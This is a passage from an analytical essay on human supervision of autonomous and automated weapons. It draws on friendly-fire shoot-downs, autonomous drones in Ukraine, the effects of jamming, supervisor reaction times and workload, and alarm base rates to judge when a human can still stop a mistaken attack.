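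The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the ship's weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

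The returning jets appeared on the screens as "unknown". People on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, already 22 December in the Red Sea, the captain decided to engage, and the ship fired a missile at an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier. Its two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit.

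About a minute later a second missile flew at another F/A-18. The pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

By then someone had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A military lawyer on the strike group's staff had noticed friendly markings on what the ship had labelled a cruise missile. Air Force Times reported that the battle watch captain, an on-duty officer who could have stopped the firing, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reported that people did call for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them.

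Investigators blamed the captain, whose decision was wrong given the information available to him, and also the people who should have helped him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes them as concluding that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent the accident. They also thought the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group.

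The equipment was still a large part of the problem. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. According to The War Zone, the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident to correct faults in Aegis.

The Gettysburg case is harder to judge than the Vincennes case. In 1988, the Vincennes's system had the correct information and the crew misread it. In 2024, the Gettysburg's system had lost some of the evidence that would have identified the jets, and the crew did not know that. A missing IFF reply therefore looked to them like evidence about the aircraft, when it was partly the result of a problem on their own ship.

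### Did anyone prevent the next loss?

These accidents give little direct support to Scharre's claim that a supervisor can limit the damage after a first wrong attack.

| Accident | Aircraft fired on | What followed | Did a person prevent another loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 1 | The missiles destroyed the airliner | No sign of it |
| Patriot, Tornado | 1 | Commanders put launchers on standby | They did not prevent the F/A-18 loss ten days later |
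| Patriot, F/A-18 | 1 | The Air Force withdrew permission to fire | Possibly |
| Gettysburg | 2 | The ship targeted a third jet but held fire | Possibly |

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers gave specific permission. The batteries launched nothing more for the rest of the campaign. The restriction may not be the reason, because Hawley points out that no more ballistic missiles came either, so the crews had fewer occasions to fire. The absence of further accidents could also be luck. The two accidents happened in the first 14 days of a 30-day campaign. If each was equally likely to happen on any day, the chance of both falling in those 14 days is (14/30)², or about 22%.

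The ban also in effect put the Patriot out of use, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission to fire. If Iraq had kept firing missiles, people would have died as a result.

Of the jets in the Gettysburg incident, the third is the one a person is most likely to have saved. Press accounts of the investigation do not explain why the ship held fire, and the Navy has blacked out many of the conclusions. Someone may have recognised the mistake, or the jet may have flown out of the engagement for some other reason. The second jet's crew survived because the missile missed, not because a supervisor intervened.

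None of these weapons kept firing at one friendly aircraft after another, which is the danger that Scharre's argument and the damage formula address. The Army had about 40 Patriot fire units in Iraq, but the campaign had only two mistaken engagements, ten days apart and with different immediate causes. Each required an unusual combination of events. The Tornado was descending in the wrong place with a transponder that wasn't working, and the F/A-18 was flying near a false missile track when someone gave an ambiguous order. The Gettysburg is a better example of a shared fault, because the IFF problem existed across the fleet, but even in that case only one ship fired, at two aircraft.

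Investigations of shoot-downs also give a biased sample. If a supervisor cancels a bad engagement, there may be no inquiry, so the public record contains mostly cases in which supervision failed. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, which people blamed on classification errors in automatic mode. Nobody appears to have counted these close calls or established what prevented the shots. Researchers can study the accidents to learn how supervision fails, but they can't tell how often it works without such a count.

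### Why the safeguards failed

Hawley traces the Patriot accidents to decisions that the Army and its contractors made years earlier. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the people who trained the crews did not hear about it. After the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Training was mostly routine drills, and inexperienced soldiers often filled key positions. The general who commissioned the study complained of an "absolute trust in automation", an example of what psychologists call automation bias.

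The Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. According to Hawley, its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement other than by stopping it. He had warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

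That history makes his explanation more credible than one devised afterwards, although it also gives him a reason to defend it. The explanation fits the F/A-18 case well, because the tactical director either did not know or forgot what a "ready" order would do in automatic mode. It fits the Tornado case less well. A better-trained crew might have waited, but they would still have faced an aircraft with a silent transponder, with no proper link to headquarters and about a minute to decide. The explanation doesn't fit the Vincennes case, where the crew believed a colleague's reports over the computer's data.

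In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on how armed forces buy software. When they fix the requirements at the start and let users try the software only near the end, operators have little chance to report a dangerous feature while it is still easy to change. Hawley describes the same process as an "irreversible waterfall", so the two explanations overlap.

The strongest support for Ding's view is that known faults went uncorrected for so long. Exercises had revealed poor IFF performance long before 2003, and the Gettysburg's crew had seen their own IFF fail repeatedly. After the shoot-down, the Navy paid for a fix, and its officials praised the industry for correcting the software quickly. The Vincennes case also offers some support. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but he recommended putting altitude on the large screens, and operators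 who had tried the display under pressure might have asked for that sooner. Software alone cannot explain the rest of the Gettysburg case, though, because somebody on the ship knew that the IFF was unreliable but the next watch did not.

Similar machines can also produce different results in different organisations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The Army had encouraged crews to rely on automatic operation, while the Navy, which changed its training after the Vincennes incident, kept people in closer control and expected them to understand the system's settings. On this view, the Patriot accidents came from the Army's habits as much as from its equipment.

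The study appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting, and Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval vessels more than 200 times since October 2023, so one accident does not establish an error rate or refute the comparison. But it does show that a navy can leave the decision to fire to humans and still make the same kind of mistake if the people involved have seldom worked together and do not challenge one another. Organisation remains a good explanation, but the Gettysburg accident points more to poor teamwork than to a preference for automatic fire.

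In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied decades of air defence systems and argued that each new layer of automation left the operator with less to do and less understanding of why the system acted. In their view, the operator remains formally in control but often lacks the time or knowledge to question a target, and armed forces have come to accept this as normal. The Patriot's history closely matches this account. Hawley also describes how its crews shifted "by degrees", over about 25 years, from running each engagement to mostly watching.

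Bode and Watts's argument is weaker for the two cruisers. Both captains actively chose to shoot rather than passively monitoring the system, and the Vincennes crew went wrong by adding false reports to good data. Bode and Watts could reply that such a choice means little when the captain sees the aircraft only as a symbol. That fairly describes the Gettysburg, but on the Vincennes the symbol came with an accurate height and IFF code that somebody could have checked.

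These explanations imply different fixes, and no single fix would have prevented every accident. A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado, and working IFF and data links the aircraft that the Gettysburg shot down. Neither would have helped the airliner, whose transponder was working. For the F/A-18 in Iraq, the most direct remedy was to make sure everyone knew a "ready" order meant "fire".

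### Three jets over Kuwait, 2026

People also shoot down the wrong aircraft without an autonomous weapon. On the night of 1–2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected and survived.

The first official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that suspicion had moved to a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18, and by May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact. The official record in Congressional Research Service's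 *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) is more cautious. Although its entries run to at least September, it cites only CENTCOM's March statement for these losses and does not name the shooter or report any inquiry findings.

If the reports are right, a pilot attacked three friendly aircraft, one more than the Gettysburg fired on, and nobody stopped the pilot after the first attack. A former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a switched-off transponder would not by itself have justified shooting. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. Crews on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were also expecting an attack when they misidentified aircraft.

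On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was that the cause was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

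## Time, communications and attention: when a supervisor can still intervene

In the hypothetical battery example, a supervisor halts the battery 45 seconds after its first wrong shot. This delay covers five steps, and the times below are also hypothetical.

| Step | What happens in the example | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that the target is heading for a friendly airfield | 12 s | 12 s |
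| Work out what is wrong | The operator checks its height and speed against the flight schedule | 20 s | 32 s |
| Decide | The operator weighs the chance that it is a real missile after all | 8 s | 40 s |
| Send the command | The operator presses the button and the signal reaches the launcher | 2 s | 42 s |
| Obey | The launcher cancels the next launch | 3 s | 45 s |

Suppose each interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach its target. The battery fires every 10 seconds, so it has launched five missiles by the time it stops. The first two have already hit, at 30 and 40 seconds, and the other three are still in the air. Three aircraft survive if the halt command also destroys missiles in flight, but all five are lost if it only prevents new launches. The number of aircraft lost therefore depends on what the halt command does as well as on how quickly the supervisor reacts.

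To save the first aircraft as well, the supervisor has to meet this condition:

time for all five steps < warning before launch + flight time

Giving supervisors more warning is often easier than making them faster. Without any warning, the supervisor in this example has 30 seconds to stop a missile and is 15 seconds late. If the screen announces each launch 20 seconds ahead, the supervisor has 50 seconds and can stop every missile in time, provided the stop command works in flight.

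The time available to intervene varies greatly. A tank's active protection system fires within a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to complete even the first step. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute. Intervention can also fail at a later step. On the Gettysburg, almost five minutes passed without a ceasefire order from the battle watch captain, although someone had already called out the mistake.

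### Three requirements that can fail separately

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor can intervene only if they have situational awareness, enough time, and a working means of taking back control or switching the weapon off, such as a radio link or a physical switch.

The officer who could have aborted the Patriot missile before it hit the American F/A-18 in 2003 had no obvious reason to do so, because the system was reporting a ballistic missile. A tank crew may know that their active protection system is about to fire towards friendly infantry and have the off switch within reach, but not have time to press it.

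The third requirement can fail even while the operator is still receiving video from the drone. The video travels to the operator on one radio link, and the operator's commands travel to the drone on another. A jammer drowns out the signal at the receiver, so a jammer near the drone may block the commands but not the video. The operator can then see a mistake happening but cannot prevent it.

The ICRC calls supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements" but "no panacea". In 2019 it found that people supervised almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, and in many cases could verify the target first. Crews mostly used the autonomous modes for limited periods, in places such as the open sea or the area around a base. These conditions help a supervisor because the crew is often close to the weapon, knows roughly when to pay attention, and has few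 civilians to worry about. A supervisor has none of these advantages with a drone that searches for targets far from its crew.

### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when people go from running a machine to watching it, using examples mainly from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the machine makes decisions faster and with more data than the person can, the person cannot really check those decisions and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

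Bainbridge also pointed to laboratory evidence that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which very little happens. In the classic experiment, from 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small regular steps and to report its rare double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

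Shorter shifts reduce a supervisor's fatigue, but rare errors are still easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) later found that this effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses came from answering "no" too quickly out of habit. A weapon's supervisor, however, often can't correct a wrong answer in time.

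All of these were simple visual tasks, whereas a missile crew has alarms, colleagues and radio traffic to keep it alert, so the percentages do not apply to a control van. The same effect probably occurs there, though, because a good weapon makes few errors for its supervisor to find. Bainbridge thought alarms only moved the problem, since somebody must then notice when the alarm has failed.

Skills fade as well. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors would not have. The Patriot's crews went through a similar change.

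When people rely on automation, some of their skills fade more than others, and this matters for supervising weapons. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A weapon supervisor's job consists almost entirely of such thinking, since pressing the halt button takes no skill.

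Supervisors also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so a supervisor with little practice must handle the hardest cases. Even without an emergency, the time people need to resume control varies widely. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car in non-urgent conditions. An average would be misleading here, because if a weapon's time limit is 15 seconds, the safeguard fails for supervisors who need 20, even if the average is under 15.

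### How many weapons one person can watch

Small attack drones in Ukraine still need several people each. Armed forces would like to reverse that ratio, and robotics researchers have a simple estimate of how far they can go:

number of machines = (time a machine can work unattended ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If each drone can fly for five minutes unattended and each check takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 11 drones. But the formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another. If two drones begin wrong attacks at the same moment and each will reach its target in 30 seconds, the supervisor has time to deal with only one. Drones are especially likely to need attention at the same time if they share software and have found the same group of targets.

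Experiments have found a limit at roughly this scale. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, performance and situational awareness were both significantly worse. The researchers suggested that performance declines sharply once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that rule, the supervisor with 11 drones is overloaded, because 11 checks of 30 seconds fill all five and a half minutes of each round. The limit would be about seven drones.

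A later result looks far more encouraging. In American field exercises that ended in 2021, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots in a mock town. Julie Adams and colleagues, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. Workload often exceeded their threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions.

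The two studies measured different jobs. The swarm commander gave tasks to whole groups of robots, which handled the details, and did not have to check whether each robot had chosen the right target. A few minutes of overload is tolerable when the worst outcome is a delayed search of a building, but it is much longer than the 30 seconds in which the supervisor of a missile battery could save an aircraft. One person may be able to command a hundred armed drones, but that is not evidence that one person can catch their mistakes.

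### What a weapon does when its link fails

Remote supervision lasts only as long as the link, so the designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do without one.

| Without a link, the weapon … | Main danger | What an enemy gains by jamming it |
|---|---|---|
| stops attacking, and returns, lands or holds fire | It leaves whatever it was protecting undefended | The enemy defeats it without firing a shot |
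| attacks only targets a person has already approved | The situation around the target may have changed | The enemy can save anything not yet on the list |
| fires only to defend itself | It may mistake a harmless approach for an attack | The enemy can provoke it into firing at the wrong thing |
| goes on choosing targets freely | Nobody can stop an error until the fuel or ammunition runs out | Very little |

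The US directive on autonomous weapons allows semi-autonomous weapons only the more cautious options on this list. If they lose their link, they must not pick new targets that an authorised person hasn't already selected. This limits the damage but does not remove it, because a drone sent to hit an approved truck will still hit it if the driver has since surrendered or an ambulance has parked alongside.

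A weapon that can act more freely without its communications link is more useful militarily, because an enemy can achieve less by jamming it. But a weapon set to keep attacking without its link is supervised only until the enemy jams it. It then becomes fully autonomous at a time the enemy has chosen, constrained only by any limits on area and duration that the crew set before launch.

### Jamming in Ukraine

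Both armies in Ukraine jam drones constantly, and their engineers have responded in two stages. They first automated the final approach. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone keeps itself pointed at it even if the signal drops out. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist saw this function in intercepted footage from the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing strike drone. In CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an operator of another Russian drone, the Lancet, describes switching on an aid called "Ira" that "takes over and does the job" at the end.

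Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has picked the target, but that person may still lose the chance to call off the attack. If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can control it for the last 18 seconds. The American crew over Serbia in 1999 turned their weapon away from the church with three seconds left, which they could not have done if the link had failed.

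In the second stage, the drone also searches for targets. CSIS judges that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found enough computing power to recognise targets on board, but none of the communications parts an operator would need. Ukraine's Hornet, which attacks Russian convoys, may also search for its own targets. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) quotes an American analyst who says it selects its own targets inside Russian-held territory. Of 13 strike videos in that analysis, nine came from more than 80 kilometres behind the front.

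These remain exceptions. In August 2026, Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* reported that machine vision was still widely used only for the last part of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Ukraine's defence minister said one Ukrainian interceptor automates 95% of the work of shooting down a drone, but the operator still selects the target and orders the strike, hromadske reported.

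Operators can also stay in control of a drone despite jamming. Some drones trail a glass fibre that carries the video and commands, and jammers cannot interfere with it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a fibre-controlled Molniya alongside the autonomous one. The fibre limits the drone's range and movement, but it lets an operator watch the video and stop an attack.

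### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested ten autonomous quadcopters against Russian troops near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* (2026), the drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about 10 minutes and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for targets on its own.

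Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no connection to the ten drones and no video to watch. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drones as cutting their own link, so it is unclear whether anyone could have recalled them during the approach, but no one could once the search began.

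The evidence is thin because it comes from one man who makes such drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The count of victims is even less reliable, because a crew that arrives afterwards can see what the drones hit but not what they mistook it for. If the drones had attacked a civilian or a wounded soldier, their users might never have found out. Ukraine reportedly bans AI in the final stage of attacks on people, and Kokhanovskyy blamed such restrictions for the project's lack of progress since. Officials have been discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rules.

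### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was sending a radio signal. Ukrainian investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator. A small commercial computer inside held pictures of the terrain and code that indicated which kinds of object the drone should attack.

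The investigators believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that it was then supposed to pick out a propane tank by itself. It failed to steer round a nearby building and blew up before it got there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

This account is better supported than the one from Bakhmut, but it relies on officials and experts from one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, not in the one that killed three people. A CSIS researcher called the incident the first documented case of its kind. CSIS had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so it may only be the first case with this much evidence.

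The camera's pictures went only to the drone's own computer, so nobody on the Russian side could have seen the building as the drone approached it, and nobody there could have called off the attack. Only the defenders could have stopped the drone, by shooting it down. Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of an autonomous Molniya within days of the attack.

A supervisor might not have saved those three people, because supervision prevents only the attacks that the supervisor does not want. A pilot with live video could have flown round the building, but would then presumably have blown up a propane tank at a petrol station in a city. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation of Russia's long-range weapons, argues that such weapons are cheap and numerous enough to be worth using even with an error rate of 25%. That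 may be true for an attacker who does not care about killing civilians.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) concludes that once a drone is out of contact, only what its operators did before launch can count as human control. This is correct for the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but too pessimistic for drones whose operators mark a particular target before the link fails, because those operators have at least looked at the target.

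### Slowing weapons to human speed

One remedy for weapons that act too fast for people to supervise is to slow them down. A Red Cross legal adviser suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to be designed and used "at human speed". The military objection is that an opponent who does not wait will win. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly US Army researchers, assume, without testing it, that future command systems will work at speeds and levels of complexity beyond what people can manage now, even with the help of today's machines. They are writing about planning and command, not the moment of firing. According to Small Wars Journal, if one side fields swarms that need no approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

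The objection that human checks take too long is right for a ship under missile attack, because the attacker determines how much time the crew has. It is much weaker for drones that search for targets. A 45-second check adds less than a tenth to the ten-minute flight of the Bakhmut quadcopters. A truck travelling at 40 km/h covers 500 metres in that time and may escape, but losing some trucks is less serious than losing a ship, and a drone that can keep the truck in view while it waits may let very few escape.

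The Ukrainian and Russian designers removed the operator mainly because of jamming, not speed. Slowing down a drone with no antenna would not help, because a supervisor could not use the extra time to intervene. Its designers would first have to give it a link that survives jamming, such as an optical fibre, or limit it to targets that a person had approved before the link was lost.

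## What the supervisor must know about the weapon

Even with a working link and time to intervene, a supervisor can stop a wrong attack only if they recognise the error. To do so, they need to know what the weapon would do if it were working correctly and how it tends to fail, because a mislabelled aircraft looks the same on the screen as a correctly labelled missile.

A supervisor who does not understand the weapon will still stop some wrong attacks, out of caution or luck, but this is of little value. A supervisor who halts one launch in five without being able to tell right attacks from wrong ones prevents 20% of each, which is about as useful as switching the weapon off one day in five.

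A supervisor cannot rely on the result of an attack to reveal a mistake. A track disappears from the radar screen whether the missile hit an enemy or a friendly aircraft, and the crew that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 may never have known for certain what they had hit. The battery may have fired again by the time news of the mistake arrives over the radio.

Scharre argues that operators control an autonomous system only if they know it well enough to predict what it will do where they are using it, including when it will fail, and can correct it when it departs from what they intended. Government delegations at the 2018 UN talks took a similar view. According to the passage quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), an operator must know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information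 to make "conscious decisions".

### Five kinds of knowledge

The supervisor needs to know what criteria the weapon uses to select targets, which are often cruder than its description suggests. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives several examples. Anti-radiation missiles home in on the radio signals of radars and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions detect the vibration, sound or radar echo of a heavy vehicle. Supervisors who know that the Phalanx gun selects targets by speed and course can see that a friendly jet flying fast towards the ship is in danger, which they would have no reason to suspect if they believed that the gun "recognises missiles".

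Supervisors also need to know the weapon's operating limits, the conditions in which it has been shown to work as intended. Project Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite images, shows why, although it only suggests targets to people and does not carry out attacks. ARI, an American policy organisation, reported in April 2026 that Maven's training images had at first come only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the Americans tried to use Maven to track refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine, it was of little use, and they had to collect Ukrainian images to add to its training. An analyst who knew where the original images came from could have expected Maven to perform poorly in Ukraine.

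The supervisor must also know which mode the weapon is in and whether its sensors are working. Hawley says the F/A-18 was lost because an officer gave a "ready" order without thinking of the automatic mode. However, Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 CNA report with a different account, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If CNA is right, the operator was mistaken about what was in the sky, and knowing the mode would not have helped.

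Failed sensors are easy to overlook because the screen does not show that evidence is missing. Sharkey notes in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that quick, automatic judgement relies on the evidence in view and ignores what is absent. The Gettysburg's new watch, for example, did not know about the IFF fault, so it had no reason to ask why the jets were silent.

Knowing about the fault may not be enough either. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots identified the lost readings within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread how it was responding to them, stalled it and crashed, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre puts this down partly to poor displays and to automation whose workings the pilots could not see.

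The supervisor must also know what is happening around the weapon. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes the standard account of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving the things nearby, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. An air defence operator might perceive a fast, descending track, understand that it is on the route that returning jets use, and project that it will turn towards the runway in 20 seconds. An operator who only perceives the track knows that an object is descending fast, but not that it is on the jets' route or where it will go next.

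Sharkey requires the supervisor to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". A ship's crew at night could never meet that standard if it were taken literally. Sharkey accepts this and rejects any weapon that a person can only veto, which would rule out most supervised weapons now in service. A less demanding test is whether the supervisor knows enough to tell the weapon's likely errors from real threats.

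The supervisor must at least know how often, and in what ways, the weapon errs in the place where it is being used. They cannot learn this from an error rate measured on a test range.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier flags as hostile 95% of hostile tracks and 2% of the others. An air defence crew uses it on one day when 500 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and on another when only 10 of 1,000 are.

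| Invented example, 1,000 tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hostile | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 10 hostile | 9.5 on average | 19.8 on average | 32% |

The classifier is the same on both days, and its maker could advertise the same figures for both. Only the mix of traffic differs. On the quiet day there are 990 harmless tracks, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, about twice the number of hostile tracks it catches. It labels a slightly larger share of all tracks correctly on the quiet day (98%, against 96.5%), even though two out of three of its alarms are false.

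The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (d × h) ÷ (d × h + f × (1 − h))

Here *d* is the share of hostile tracks the classifier catches, *f* is the share of other tracks it wrongly flags, and *h* is the share of all tracks that are hostile. A manufacturer can measure *d* and *f* in tests, although both may change in the field. The supervisor has to estimate *h*, which the manufacturer can't supply because it depends on the war, the place and the hour.

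A 32% chance that an alarm is right does not mean that the crew should hold fire. A one-in-three chance of a real missile is a serious danger to a ship. But it does mean that a second piece of evidence is worth a few seconds' wait. Suppose friendly aircraft answer an IFF query 95% of the time and enemy missiles never do. Of the 19.8 false alarms, only about one will be an aircraft that fails to answer, so a silent track with an alarm is hostile about 91% of the time. (This assumes that the aircraft the classifier gets wrong answer as reliably as the rest.)

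Now suppose that the ship's own IFF equipment has failed. Every aircraft will seem silent, so silence is no longer evidence of a threat, and the chance that an alarm is right is back at 32%. A crew that does not know about the fault will still believe it is 91%. Although they correctly apply a good rule, about two of every three tracks they fire on will be harmless.

In 2003, the Patriot faced more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, only about one in 85 of the invented classifier's alarms would have been right. The real Patriot did much better. Still, for even half of the alarms to be right, a classifier with the invented one's detection rate could wrongly flag only about one friendly aircraft in 4,200.

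The Army has since changed how crews use the system. According to a manual that Brookings quotes, they may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide", but they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. Automatic engagement is sensible for ballistic missiles, since few friendly aircraft fly like one. But the new rules would not have protected the British Tornado, because they depend on how the computer classifies the target, and it had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

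Knowing what the errors have in common also helps the supervisor. If nearly all the false alarms in the example come from jets descending to land, the crew can trust an alarm about a low, level track far out at sea and spend their time on alarms about descending tracks. They could not learn this from the overall 2% alone.

### Predicting a weapon and understanding it

Wood argues that soldiers supervising a weapon need to know when it will work and when it won't, but not why. He says explanations of how it reaches its outputs mainly help the engineers who design and repair it. Holland Michel (2020) goes further in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, arguing that military AI should do what people expect and do it for intelligible reasons.

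They also disagree about what prediction means. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps unknown tunnels. However reliable the drone is, nobody can list its movements in advance, because nobody knows what is down there. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether people can predict what the drone will do in a given situation. This is the right question for a supervisor, who can see the situation as it develops.

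Wood models the supervisor on the handler of a combat dog. The handler cannot look into the dog's mind, and an animal psychologist may know far more about why dogs behave as they do. But after long training and work with this particular dog, the handler is better at predicting what it will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and doubts that a written description of them would help a stranger much.

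The analogy holds in that the predictability of both a dog and a weapon depends on who is predicting. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, likewise conclude that a weapon's predictability and understandability vary with its users and surroundings. In other respects, a dog is easier to get to know. Its handler watches it all day, whereas the crew of a missile battery may never see their weapon fire at a real target. A dog's character also does not change overnight, whereas developers may retrain a learned system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version, as Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. After such an update, a supervisor's long experience with the weapon may no longer apply.

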